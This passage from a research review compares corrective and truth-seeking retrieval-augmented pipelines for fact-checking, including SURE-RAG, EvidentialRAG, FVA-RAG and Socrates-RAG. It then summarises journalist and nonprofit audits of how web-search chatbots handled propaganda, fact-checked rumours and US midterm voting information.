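Reducing the share of questions answered from 50% to 30% raises the share of answers that are supported by almost 20 percentage points. It also leaves 200 more questions unanswered, including 69 for which the evidence was sufficient. SURE-RAG has a clear advantage over averaging only at 30%, partly because only about a third of the examples seem to have had sufficient evidence. Any method that answers 70% of them must therefore give many unsupported answers.

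Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The Comprehensive RAG Benchmark (*CRAG*; Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 point for an accurate answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. If unsupported answers count as wrong, SURE-RAG scores 202 points when it answers 30% of cases, 140 at 50% and −64 at 70%. If errors carry no penalty, answering 50% is better than answering 30%. In general, if an error loses *c* points, a system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 80% when *c* is 4.

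However, an unsupported answer is not necessarily false. In many of the test examples, the answer was correct and the researchers had only removed the evidence for it. The examples also did not include passages that contradicted one another, and removing the measures of conflict or disagreement did not lower the classification score. On HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, SURE-RAG had an F1 of 0.33 at detecting unsafe answers, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Its thresholds would need retesting before use on real claims.

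### EvidentialRAG: answer, explain or abstain

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, published in July, add a third option, which is to explain the disagreement. For each passage, a small model scores the evidence *e*ⱼ for each of *M* candidate answers. The system converts the scores into a belief *b*ⱼ in each answer and an uncertainty *u*:

*b*ⱼ = *e*ⱼ/(Σ*e* + *M*)  and  *u* = *M*/(Σ*e* + *M*)

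An irrelevant passage has scores near zero, so nearly all its weight goes to uncertainty. To combine two passages, the system calculates their conflict *K* by multiplying each belief from one passage by the beliefs in different answers from the other, and adding the results. The combined uncertainty is

*U* = *u*₁*u*₂ + λ*K*

with λ set to 0.6. The remaining weight goes to the candidate answers in proportion to their support that does not conflict. The system adds further passages one at a time. It answers directly if the final *U* is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if *U* is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is higher.

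Whether Pogba quit is a question with two candidate answers. In this example, each article gets a made-up evidence score of 8 for the answer it supports, which gives a belief of 0.8 in that answer and an uncertainty of 0.2. The table shows the results of the formulas.

| Passages, in order | "He quit" | "He did not quit" | *U* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehr | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 | Answers "he quit" |
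| Mehr, BBC | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | Explains the disagreement |
| Mehr, a copy of Mehr, BBC | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.47 | Explains the disagreement |
| BBC, Mehr, a copy of Mehr | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.22 | Answers "he quit" |

With one article on each side, the system responds sensibly. But the last two rows contain the same three passages, and their order determines whether the user gets a warning or a false answer. The method also counts a copy as new evidence and treats all sources as equally reliable. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source credibility in future versions.

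Hossain and colleagues run their main test on what they call the "CRAG ambiguous subset". The name is confusing because CRAG can mean either the Comprehensive RAG Benchmark or Corrective RAG, the method they compare theirs with. They attribute the subset to the benchmark, which has 4,409 questions of eight types, including comparisons and questions with false premises, but no type called "ambiguous". In Corrective RAG, "Ambiguous" is a grade for search results. Hossain and colleagues describe the subset's evidence as intentionally unreliable or contradictory, but they do not state how many questions it contains or how they selected them, so it is best to treat it as their own selection from the benchmark.

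The table gives their results in per cent. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains at least one unsupported or contradicted statement.

| System | Hallucination | Conflict resolution | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 68.4 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3 | 35.2 | 25.1 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8 | 51.2 | 39.2 |

The name "conflict resolution" is misleading, because a response earns credit for stating that the sources disagree and summarising both sides without committing to one. EvidentialRAG has explicit instructions to do this and Corrective RAG does not, so EvidentialRAG's 16-point lead is unsurprising. The measure does not show that EvidentialRAG is better at identifying which source is right.

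The lower hallucination rate is more meaningful, but EvidentialRAG also abstained more often. If abstentions contained no hallucinations, about 57% of its other responses contained them, compared with about 60% for Corrective RAG. By that calculation, most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. A test with higher thresholds is evidence against this explanation, because abstention fell to 28.4% and hallucination to 32.1%. That result is hard to explain, since answering more questions on unreliable evidence should normally produce more unsupported statements.

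On the benchmark's standard questions, Corrective RAG scored 54.1% exact matches and EvidentialRAG scored 53.8%. EvidentialRAG was faster, taking 2.1 seconds per question compared with 3.5 for Corrective RAG. Hossain and colleagues ran both systems with the same models and documents, and they caution that this setup may differ from the one Corrective RAG's developers used.

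## Which approach reaches better verdicts?

No published experiment seems to have run a corrective and a truth-seeking pipeline on the same claims with the same model and search budget. The closest comparison is Li and Flanigan's tests of RAC on biographies, where models made fewer errors when they received documents before writing than when the system corrected their drafts afterwards. This result may not carry over to claims, because a biography contains many details that a search may not cover, while a verdict is a single answer.

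Other experiments change one part of the process, such as whether the model starts with an answer or searches first. Neither order consistently leads to better verdicts. A wrong first answer can ruin the search, but it hardly affects some models, and deliberately looking for counter-evidence can undo much of the harm.

### Starting a search with an answer in mind

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave models 200 questions about fictional people and events, so that no model could know the answers from memory. One question asked who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Each question had its own small collection of documents, in which three first-hand records supported the right answer and three later records supported a wrong one. The model could search or open a document up to eight times.

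In one version, the model received only the question, as in a truth-seeking pipeline. In another, it had to state its own hypothesis before searching, which resembles a corrective pipeline. Stating a hypothesis first changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points across nine models, and only the largest gain was statistically clear. But the models had no prior information about the subjects, so their hypotheses were probably vague or random. A draft about a real claim is more likely to contain a specific error.

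In two further versions, a user suggested a right or wrong answer and asked the model to check it, which gives a better idea of what a specific draft might do. The table shows how many percentage points a wrong suggestion changed accuracy by, and how accuracy changed again when the researchers also told the model to look for evidence against its leading answer.

| Model | Wrong suggestion | Added instruction to seek counter-evidence |
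|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | Not tested |

The wrong suggestion affected models at different stages. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and the share of runs in which it found any evidence for the right answer fell from 76% to 21%. The search matched keywords, so a query containing the wrong name favoured documents that mentioned it. MiniMax usually found and opened the counter-evidence, but still gave the wrong answer in 45% of those runs. That may be why the instruction didn't help MiniMax, which opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate.

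Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. If Luna's own drafts affected it as much as a user's suggestions, drafting first would help only if more than about 59% of the drafts were correct (43.5/(43.5 + 30.5)). This would favour drafting first on familiar subjects and searching first for new rumours. But models may defer to a user more than to their own drafts, so the real threshold could differ.

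### FVA-RAG: looking for evidence against the draft

*FVA-RAG*, which Mayank Ravishankara published in December 2025, makes the search for counter-evidence a fixed part of the system. It has three phases:

1. The system retrieves documents with the user's question, and the model drafts an answer from them.
2. The model writes queries intended to find evidence against the draft, such as refutations or retractions, and the system searches again.
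3. A smaller model estimates the probability *p*ⱼ that each new passage contradicts the draft. If the highest of these probabilities is at least 0.5, the system rejects the draft, and the main model writes a new answer using both sets of documents. Otherwise the draft stands.

This design mixes the two approaches. As in a corrective pipeline, the draft determines what the system searches for next. But the draft already relies on retrieved documents, and a revised answer draws on evidence from both searches, as in a truth-seeking pipeline.

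Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. One question is whether defibrillation is recommended when a patient's heart has flatlined. The draft answer repeated the television myth that a shock can restart the heart, and FVA-RAG corrected it to say that guidelines recommend CPR instead.

The comparison systems were prompt-based versions of Self-RAG and Corrective RAG (CRAG). All three systems used GPT-4o, made at most two searches per question and received up to three passages per search. They searched stored collections instead of the live web. The second collection contained more counter-evidence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

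| System | Standard collection | More counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.11 | 72.22 |
| CRAG | 71.36 | 73.93 |
| FVA-RAG | 79.80 | 80.05 |

With the standard collection, FVA-RAG correctly answered 117 questions that CRAG got wrong, and missed 48 that CRAG got right. Against Self-RAG, the counts were 133 and 62. With the second collection, they were 107 and 57 against CRAG, and 124 and 60 against Self-RAG.

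These counts compare different systems, so they don't show how many correct drafts FVA-RAG overturned. Ravishankara reports neither the accuracy of the drafts nor a plain RAG baseline, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from searching for counter-evidence. With the second collection, FVA-RAG rejected 239 drafts instead of 200 but answered only two more questions correctly. CRAG answered 21 more correctly with that collection, which suggests that a system can benefit from counter-evidence without searching for it specifically.

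The study has other limitations. It has a single author, and GPT-4o both wrote and judged the answers. CRAG normally turns to the web when its first search is poor, but here it could only search the same collection again. Most importantly, TruthfulQA consists of questions that people are prone to answer falsely, so doubting the draft probably helps more often than it would on ordinary claims.

Looking for counter-evidence can also make the system reject a correct draft, because one contradicting passage is enough. Suppose the draft correctly says that Paul Pogba did not quit international football. A search for evidence against it would probably find the Mehr article, and the system would reject the draft. It would then prompt the model to acknowledge that the draft was invalidated, which would push the model towards the false story. The model could still reach the correct verdict if the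 first search had found the BBC report.

### Searching for one side of a claim

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested one-sided searches in HerO, a truth-seeking pipeline in which a model writes an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, then the pipeline searches for real text that resembles it. They had Llama 3.1 8B write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides, and ran each version on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims.

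The supporting and refuting articles led to different evidence, with only about 42% of all retrieved documents appearing in both searches. Yet the supporting articles increased the number of "supported" verdicts only from 142 to 162, and the refuting articles changed no label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points. More individual verdicts may have changed, since opposite changes cancel out in these totals.

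The AVeriTeC score, which requires adequate evidence as well as a correct verdict, was 0.522 with balanced articles, 0.490 with refuting ones and 0.480 with supporting ones. For 94 of the 500 claims, such as "5G causes COVID-19", Llama refused at least once to write in support, so the supporting search was less one-sided than intended.

These verdicts were much more stable than those of the worst-affected models in Xiao and Yu's experiment. HerO searched the AVeriTeC competition's ready-made collection, so any query could probably retrieve useful evidence. A one-sided search might harm verdicts more on the open web.

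### Socrates-RAG: choosing the next query

A system that searches without a draft can also start with bad evidence, and its next query determines whether it finds anything better. In *Socrates-RAG*, published in September 2026, Zhao, Zou and Liu describe a system that compares the possible answers and uses this query to search for a fact that would distinguish them. It can use what it learns in a second query, and it abstains if the evidence still doesn't settle the question.

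For the Pogba claim, the possible answers are that he quit and that he did not. Another search for "Pogba quits France" might return more copies of the false report. It would be better to search for whether Pogba or the French football federation had confirmed the report, which could lead to his denial.

The researchers tested the system on 48 fictional cases. In each one, the first results included several pages that repeated the same false answer, while an official record elsewhere in the collection had the right one. In half of the cases, one good query could find this record. In the other half, the first query could find only the name of an archive or rule, which the second query had to include.

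For comparison, the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote ordinary queries about the topic. Both methods could make two searches and received three documents from each.

| Method | One-step cases solved (of 24) | Two-step cases solved (of 24) | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary queries | 24 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

In seven of the eight cases that only Socrates-RAG solved, its second query used a name from the first query's results. The ordinary queries used only broad terms and returned more copies of the false answer. Two systems that could only filter or combine the first results solved none of the eight cases, because those results did not include the official record. One gave a wrong answer in all eight, and the other gave a wrong answer in four and abstained in the rest.

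Every test case had a decisive record that two searches could reach, but real rumours often have no such record. The documents also followed fixed templates, and the test used only one model. In a small preliminary test where the first results already showed the record's identifying numbers, Socrates-RAG solved 12 of 12 cases and ordinary queries solved 11, so the method helps mainly when a later search depends on what an earlier one found.

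### Two studies of COVID-19 claims

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 alone with four RAG systems that searched the abstracts of about 127,000 scientific papers, in *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*. They used 500 claims from social media and news, and another 500 that GPT-4 had written from the same papers. Half of each set was true. LOTR-RAG, short for "Lord of the Retrievers", merges the results of two retrievers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

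| System | Social media and news claims | Claims written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 85.6 | 96.0 |
| Plain RAG | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| LOTR-RAG | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| CRAG | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Self-RAG | 97.3 | 97.8 |

All four systems search before answering. The versions of CRAG and Self-RAG in this study also check the finished answer, and if the documents don't support it, they search again or rewrite it. This makes them truth-seeking pipelines with a correction step at the end.

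On the social media and news claims, plain RAG added nine points, and CRAG and Self-RAG added about two more than LOTR-RAG. The correction step may not explain those two points, because CRAG could also search the web and Self-RAG could reword the claim and try again. The claims written by GPT-4 are less informative, since GPT-4 judged 96% of them correctly without searching.

The exact scores are also uncertain. Accuracies of 95.1% and 97.3% are impossible with exactly 500 verdicts, so the calculation probably left out some answers, perhaps those of "don't know". One published example is clearly wrong. Given a claim that pangolins had passed the virus directly to humans, CRAG labelled it true and discussed a future wave of infections.

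A follow-up, *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Agent...* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), checks 50 misleading articles of 2 to 17 pages instead of single claims. The system splits each article into sections, extracts the claims about COVID-19 and checks each claim against the papers. It uses GPT-4o mini, and in the Self-RAG version GPT-4o reviews the results.

The researchers scored how closely the output matched experts' claims and explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. LOTR-RAG scored 0.629, the version with Self-RAG 0.577, and GPT-4o mini alone 0.279. The appendix gives different scores for the two RAG versions, 0.521 and 0.460, but the version with Self-RAG is again slightly worse. Much of the lead over GPT-4o mini alone probably comes from finding more of the claims in the article, so these scores are not comparable with the accuracy figures in the first study.

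Huang and colleagues suggest that Self-RAG's rewriting may have removed important details. For instance, it could turn "5G is the origin of the virus" into a claim about "the human-made origin of the COVID-19 virus". The system would then search for evidence on laboratory leaks and never check the claim about 5G. An extra correction step can therefore make a verdict worse if it changes the claim being checked.

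### What correction costs

*When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests five correction methods. Three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters drafted answers to questions about financial reports, and each method received the same drafts and evidence. The researchers listed the facts that a complete answer needed. They measured the recovery rate *f*, the share of missing or wrong facts that a method fixed, and the damage rate *d*, the share of correct facts that it spoiled.

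This is the same trade-off as between beneficial corrections and harmful overrides, but for facts instead of verdicts. If *m* is the share of facts that the draft misses or gets wrong, correction is worthwhile only if *m* is above *d*/(*f* + *d*). The break-even column in the table gives this threshold, calculated from the average rates.

| Method | Recovered | Damaged | Break-even *m* | Model calls per question | Tokens per question |
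|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 45% | 1.00 | 3,417 |
| Three checks and a vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 36% | 3.00 | 10,467 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 29% | 4.00 | 11,960 |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 15% | 3.58 | 8,240 |
| CAR | 14.6% | 2.1% | 13% | 1.54 | 5,343 |

Simply asking a model to check and revise its draft would make the draft worse on average unless at least 45% of the necessary facts were missing or wrong. RARR's small edits do much less damage, so it can improve drafts with fewer missing or wrong facts.

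CAR (Calibrated Answer Repair) is the researchers' own method. It first estimates how much is wrong with the draft and leaves it alone if correction is unlikely to help, which happened with 46% of drafts. Otherwise, it directs the model to a specific passage and allows only an addition or a local replacement. On one dataset, Qwen3-14B's drafts scored 31.1%. CAR raised this to 35.6%, but CAR without limits on rewriting lowered it to 27.4%. CAR also needs hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to set its thresholds. The table leaves out the resources needed for this labelling and for searching.

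Truth-seeking pipelines have no draft to repair, but their repeated searches add text and time. In Zhao and colleagues' test, Socrates-RAG generated 84% more text than ordinary querying and took about 25 seconds per question instead of 16. Li and colleagues report that every system in their COVID-19 study cost less than $0.08 per query, and Huang and colleagues report less than $0.05. The studies used different models and tasks, so these prices don't show which approach is cheaper.

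### Long answers and single claims

If a system searches separately for every fact, longer answers take more searches to correct. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a method that retrieves five web pages per fact, so an answer with 20 facts needs 20 searches and up to 100 pages. Checking related facts together can reduce the number of searches. The examples used to train *EAVer* (2026), a model that checks long answers this way, contain an average of 2.24 searches each. For a single claim, correction takes little extra computation, because a draft verdict adds only one short model call.

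The two approaches can also fail in different ways. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that selecting evidence before writing makes later checks take less work, but the answer can omit a true fact if the system overlooks a passage. A model that drafts first can include that fact from memory. However, *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that a model checking its own draft may repeat the reasoning that caused the error.

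For a long answer, the biography results favour giving the model documents first and then correcting only the statements the evidence contradicts. Correction alone makes more sense when the text already exists, as with a news summary that someone wants to check before publishing.

When checking a single claim, the system already has a statement to investigate, so it doesn't need a draft to guide the search. A closed-book verdict can still be a useful warning if the system records it separately and hides it from the model that reads the evidence. If it differs from the evidence-based verdict, the system could search for a fact that would settle the difference, much as Socrates-RAG does. This would add one model call for most claims, and further searches only when the verdicts differ.

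## How do chatbots with web search handle false claims in circulation?

Most of the experiments described so far used fixed claims and stored collections of documents. When someone asks ChatGPT or Gemini about a rumour, the answer depends on what is on the web at that moment, which could be several refutations or only copies of the rumour. Journalists, fact-checkers and nonprofits have tested public chatbots under these conditions. They can't control the evidence, but they test newer claims on products much closer to the ones people use.

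### State propaganda

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, a neutral one that asked whether the story happened and a leading one that assumed it had and asked why. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three show above their results.

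NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate yes or no (or challenged the false premise), whether it analysed the premise or the sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classified answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

The chatbots debunked the false narratives in roughly 135 of 180 answers, or about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

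To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a response as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often than the search engines. The standard is lenient because a search engine passes with one sound link, even if the user never opens it.

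Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft.

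AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage may come from how the models read what they found rather than from avoiding propaganda sites. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In another audit, NewsGuard found that Copilot answered a question about the same petition with a false figure from AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. DeepSeek was prompted in Mandarin, while NPR asked its questions in English, and a search in another language can return different pages.

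State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These sources may have misled the model, as misleading documents did in the RAGuard experiments. But the hardest narratives may also be the ones that reliable outlets had not covered. A working paper that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich described to NPR similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

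### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has tested how chatbots' answers change when a refutation is published. Since February 2026, its reporters have written neutral questions about claims they were checking and put them to several models just before publishing the fact-check and again afterwards. The models were Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

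The list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after it. A single entry can cover several models, and Full Fact doesn't give the number of questions or correct answers, so there is no error rate to compare with NPR's.

Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concern images or video. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane, but every model that had been wrong about it answered correctly after Full Fact published its article. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact-check to reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called the image real.

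Corrections could also introduce new errors. Grok rightly answered that Keir Starmer had not banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, but attributed an invented remark to Mamdani. After the fact-check appeared, Grok dropped the remark but said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

When a model corrects itself by citing a fact-check, it may only be copying a published verdict. Such copying, known as leakage, inflates scores in academic tests, but it still helps the user. However, this reliance on fact-checks makes chatbots least dependable in the hours or days before anyone has checked a claim, when many people are likely to ask about it. In the Pogba case, someone who asked after the first tabloid stories but before his denial might have found only those stories.

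Google replied that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel", and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. However, Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer interface (API), and said the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open the link has to answer without the image or video.

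*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of chatbots that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had created themselves. A written rumour contains names and events that a chatbot can search for, but there may be no text online about a new fake picture.

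### The same question every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its AI benchmark, gives reason to doubt that an answer would have stayed the same without the fact-check, as a before-and-after comparison assumes. Full Fact's team asked leading models (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) the same questions every day for ten weeks. Annotators scored the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support.

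Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. The main weaknesses were that chatbots presented outdated information as current or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Models were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

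This variation can look like learning. Suppose a chatbot answers each question correctly on a random 80% of days. If a tester takes only the questions it got wrong and asks them again a week later, 80% of the new answers will be right, even if nothing on the web has changed. Full Fact's strongest evidence that its articles improved the answers is therefore that some corrected answers cited them. To measure the effect, a tester would have to ask each question several times before and after publication, and also count right answers that turned wrong.

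Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer either, because official pages can be out of date. In September 2026, Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reported that Stirling Council's website had given the weekly payment for asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86, although the payment had been £9.95 since June 2025. A system that weights sources by credibility would probably have relied on the council's page.

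### Voting rules before the US midterms

Outdated facts were also a problem in a much larger American test. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the research firm Dewey Digital to collect answers about 63 close races in the November 2026 elections. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) gives interim results from 151,872 answers by ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers copied most of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording resembles what people type.

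In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates varied more by product than by question. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

These questions nearly always have an official answer online, so missing evidence probably doesn't explain most of the errors. More likely, the chatbots drew on pages about earlier elections or other states, which look relevant and come from trustworthy sources but give the wrong date. The same voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish, compared with 14% in English.

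McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the findings for NPR in November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises that report and the companies' replies. Anthropic pointed out that IFPG did part of its research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI replied that the experiment did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT, but this reply seems to have been about a separate test in which NPR pressed five chatbots to suggest candidates.

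States United's *AI and Elections*, a smaller study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the same elections, is more favourable on accuracy, which it found was improving. But it also found the answers incomplete and inconsistent. In a statement about the study, States United said the platforms often relied on crowdsourced websites instead of authoritative sources.

### Why the results differ

The choice of claims and the timing probably explain much of the contrast between NPR's results and Full Fact's. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives NPR tested, and some had circulated for months, so there had been time for refutations to appear. Full Fact asked its first questions before its own refutation was online, and most of those questions were about pictures. IFPG's voting-logistics questions were about rules and deadlines, not rumours.

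The phrasing also varied. NPR's leading questions push the model toward accepting a falsehood, which makes them harder than Full Fact's neutral ones, but they also give the search the names and events of a documented hoax. IFPG's autocomplete phrases are the most natural of the three, but they are short and may leave out the state or year needed for the search.

The way an audit scores answers can change its headline figure by a factor of two or more. NewsGuard (2025) collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots in June 2025 and counted both false answers and refusals as failures. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of four chatbots that treats an answer as flawed if it contains an error, leans towards a party or cites a poor source. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the share for factual errors alone. The table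 shows a broad and a narrow count for each test.

| Test | Broad count | Share of answers | Narrow count | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | False information or no answer | 40% | False information | 28% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, election questions | Error, bias or poor source | 90% | Factual error | 36% |
| IFPG, October 2026, all questions | Clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% | Clear factual error | 5.1% |

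A NewsGuard audit from August 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Here too, refusals account for most of the gap. The Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which leaves users without a correction but does not repeat the falsehood to them.

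It is harder to establish whether search was switched on. NPR's chatbots all had internet access. Some of the models in Full Fact's test clearly searched, since they cited its articles, but Full Fact does not state whether all of them could. In an older test, NewsGuard (2025) found that chatbots spread false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots starting to search the web and declining fewer questions. Because both changes happened in the same year, we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise came from searching. According to Euronews (2025), the French company Mistral, whose chatbot did poorly in another test that year, attributed its problems to differences between assistants with and without web search.

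### What outsiders cannot see

A tester sees the question, the answer and the citations, but rarely all the documents the model received, and the citations are an imperfect substitute for them. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search returned the original within the first three results for every excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining, invented links, and cited copies in place of originals. Those products are long out of date, but citations remain incomplete. NPR mentions a recent paper from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in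 Google's AI Overviews. Google replied that an overview sometimes draws on several pages.

Products also change without notice. Google updated some of its responses after NPR's test, so nobody can repeat the test under the original conditions. Answers may depend on who is asking, too. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying this think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about chatbots' accuracy or bias.

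Testers also can't see the order of the steps without the developer's logs. An answer that rejects a rumour and cites two articles could come from a model that searched first, or from one that drafted "this is false" from memory and then looked for support. These tests therefore can't show whether corrective or truth-seeking pipelines handle rumours better. Asking the same model on the same day with search on and off would at least show how much the search contributes.

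Users can add a correction step themselves by asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer this way. NPR did not test this advice, and a second answer may sometimes be better by chance alone. Asking again in the same conversation may also be risky, because some models in experiments by Pagadala and colleagues answered less accurately when the conversation already contained a confident wrong answer. Starting a new conversation would avoid that risk.
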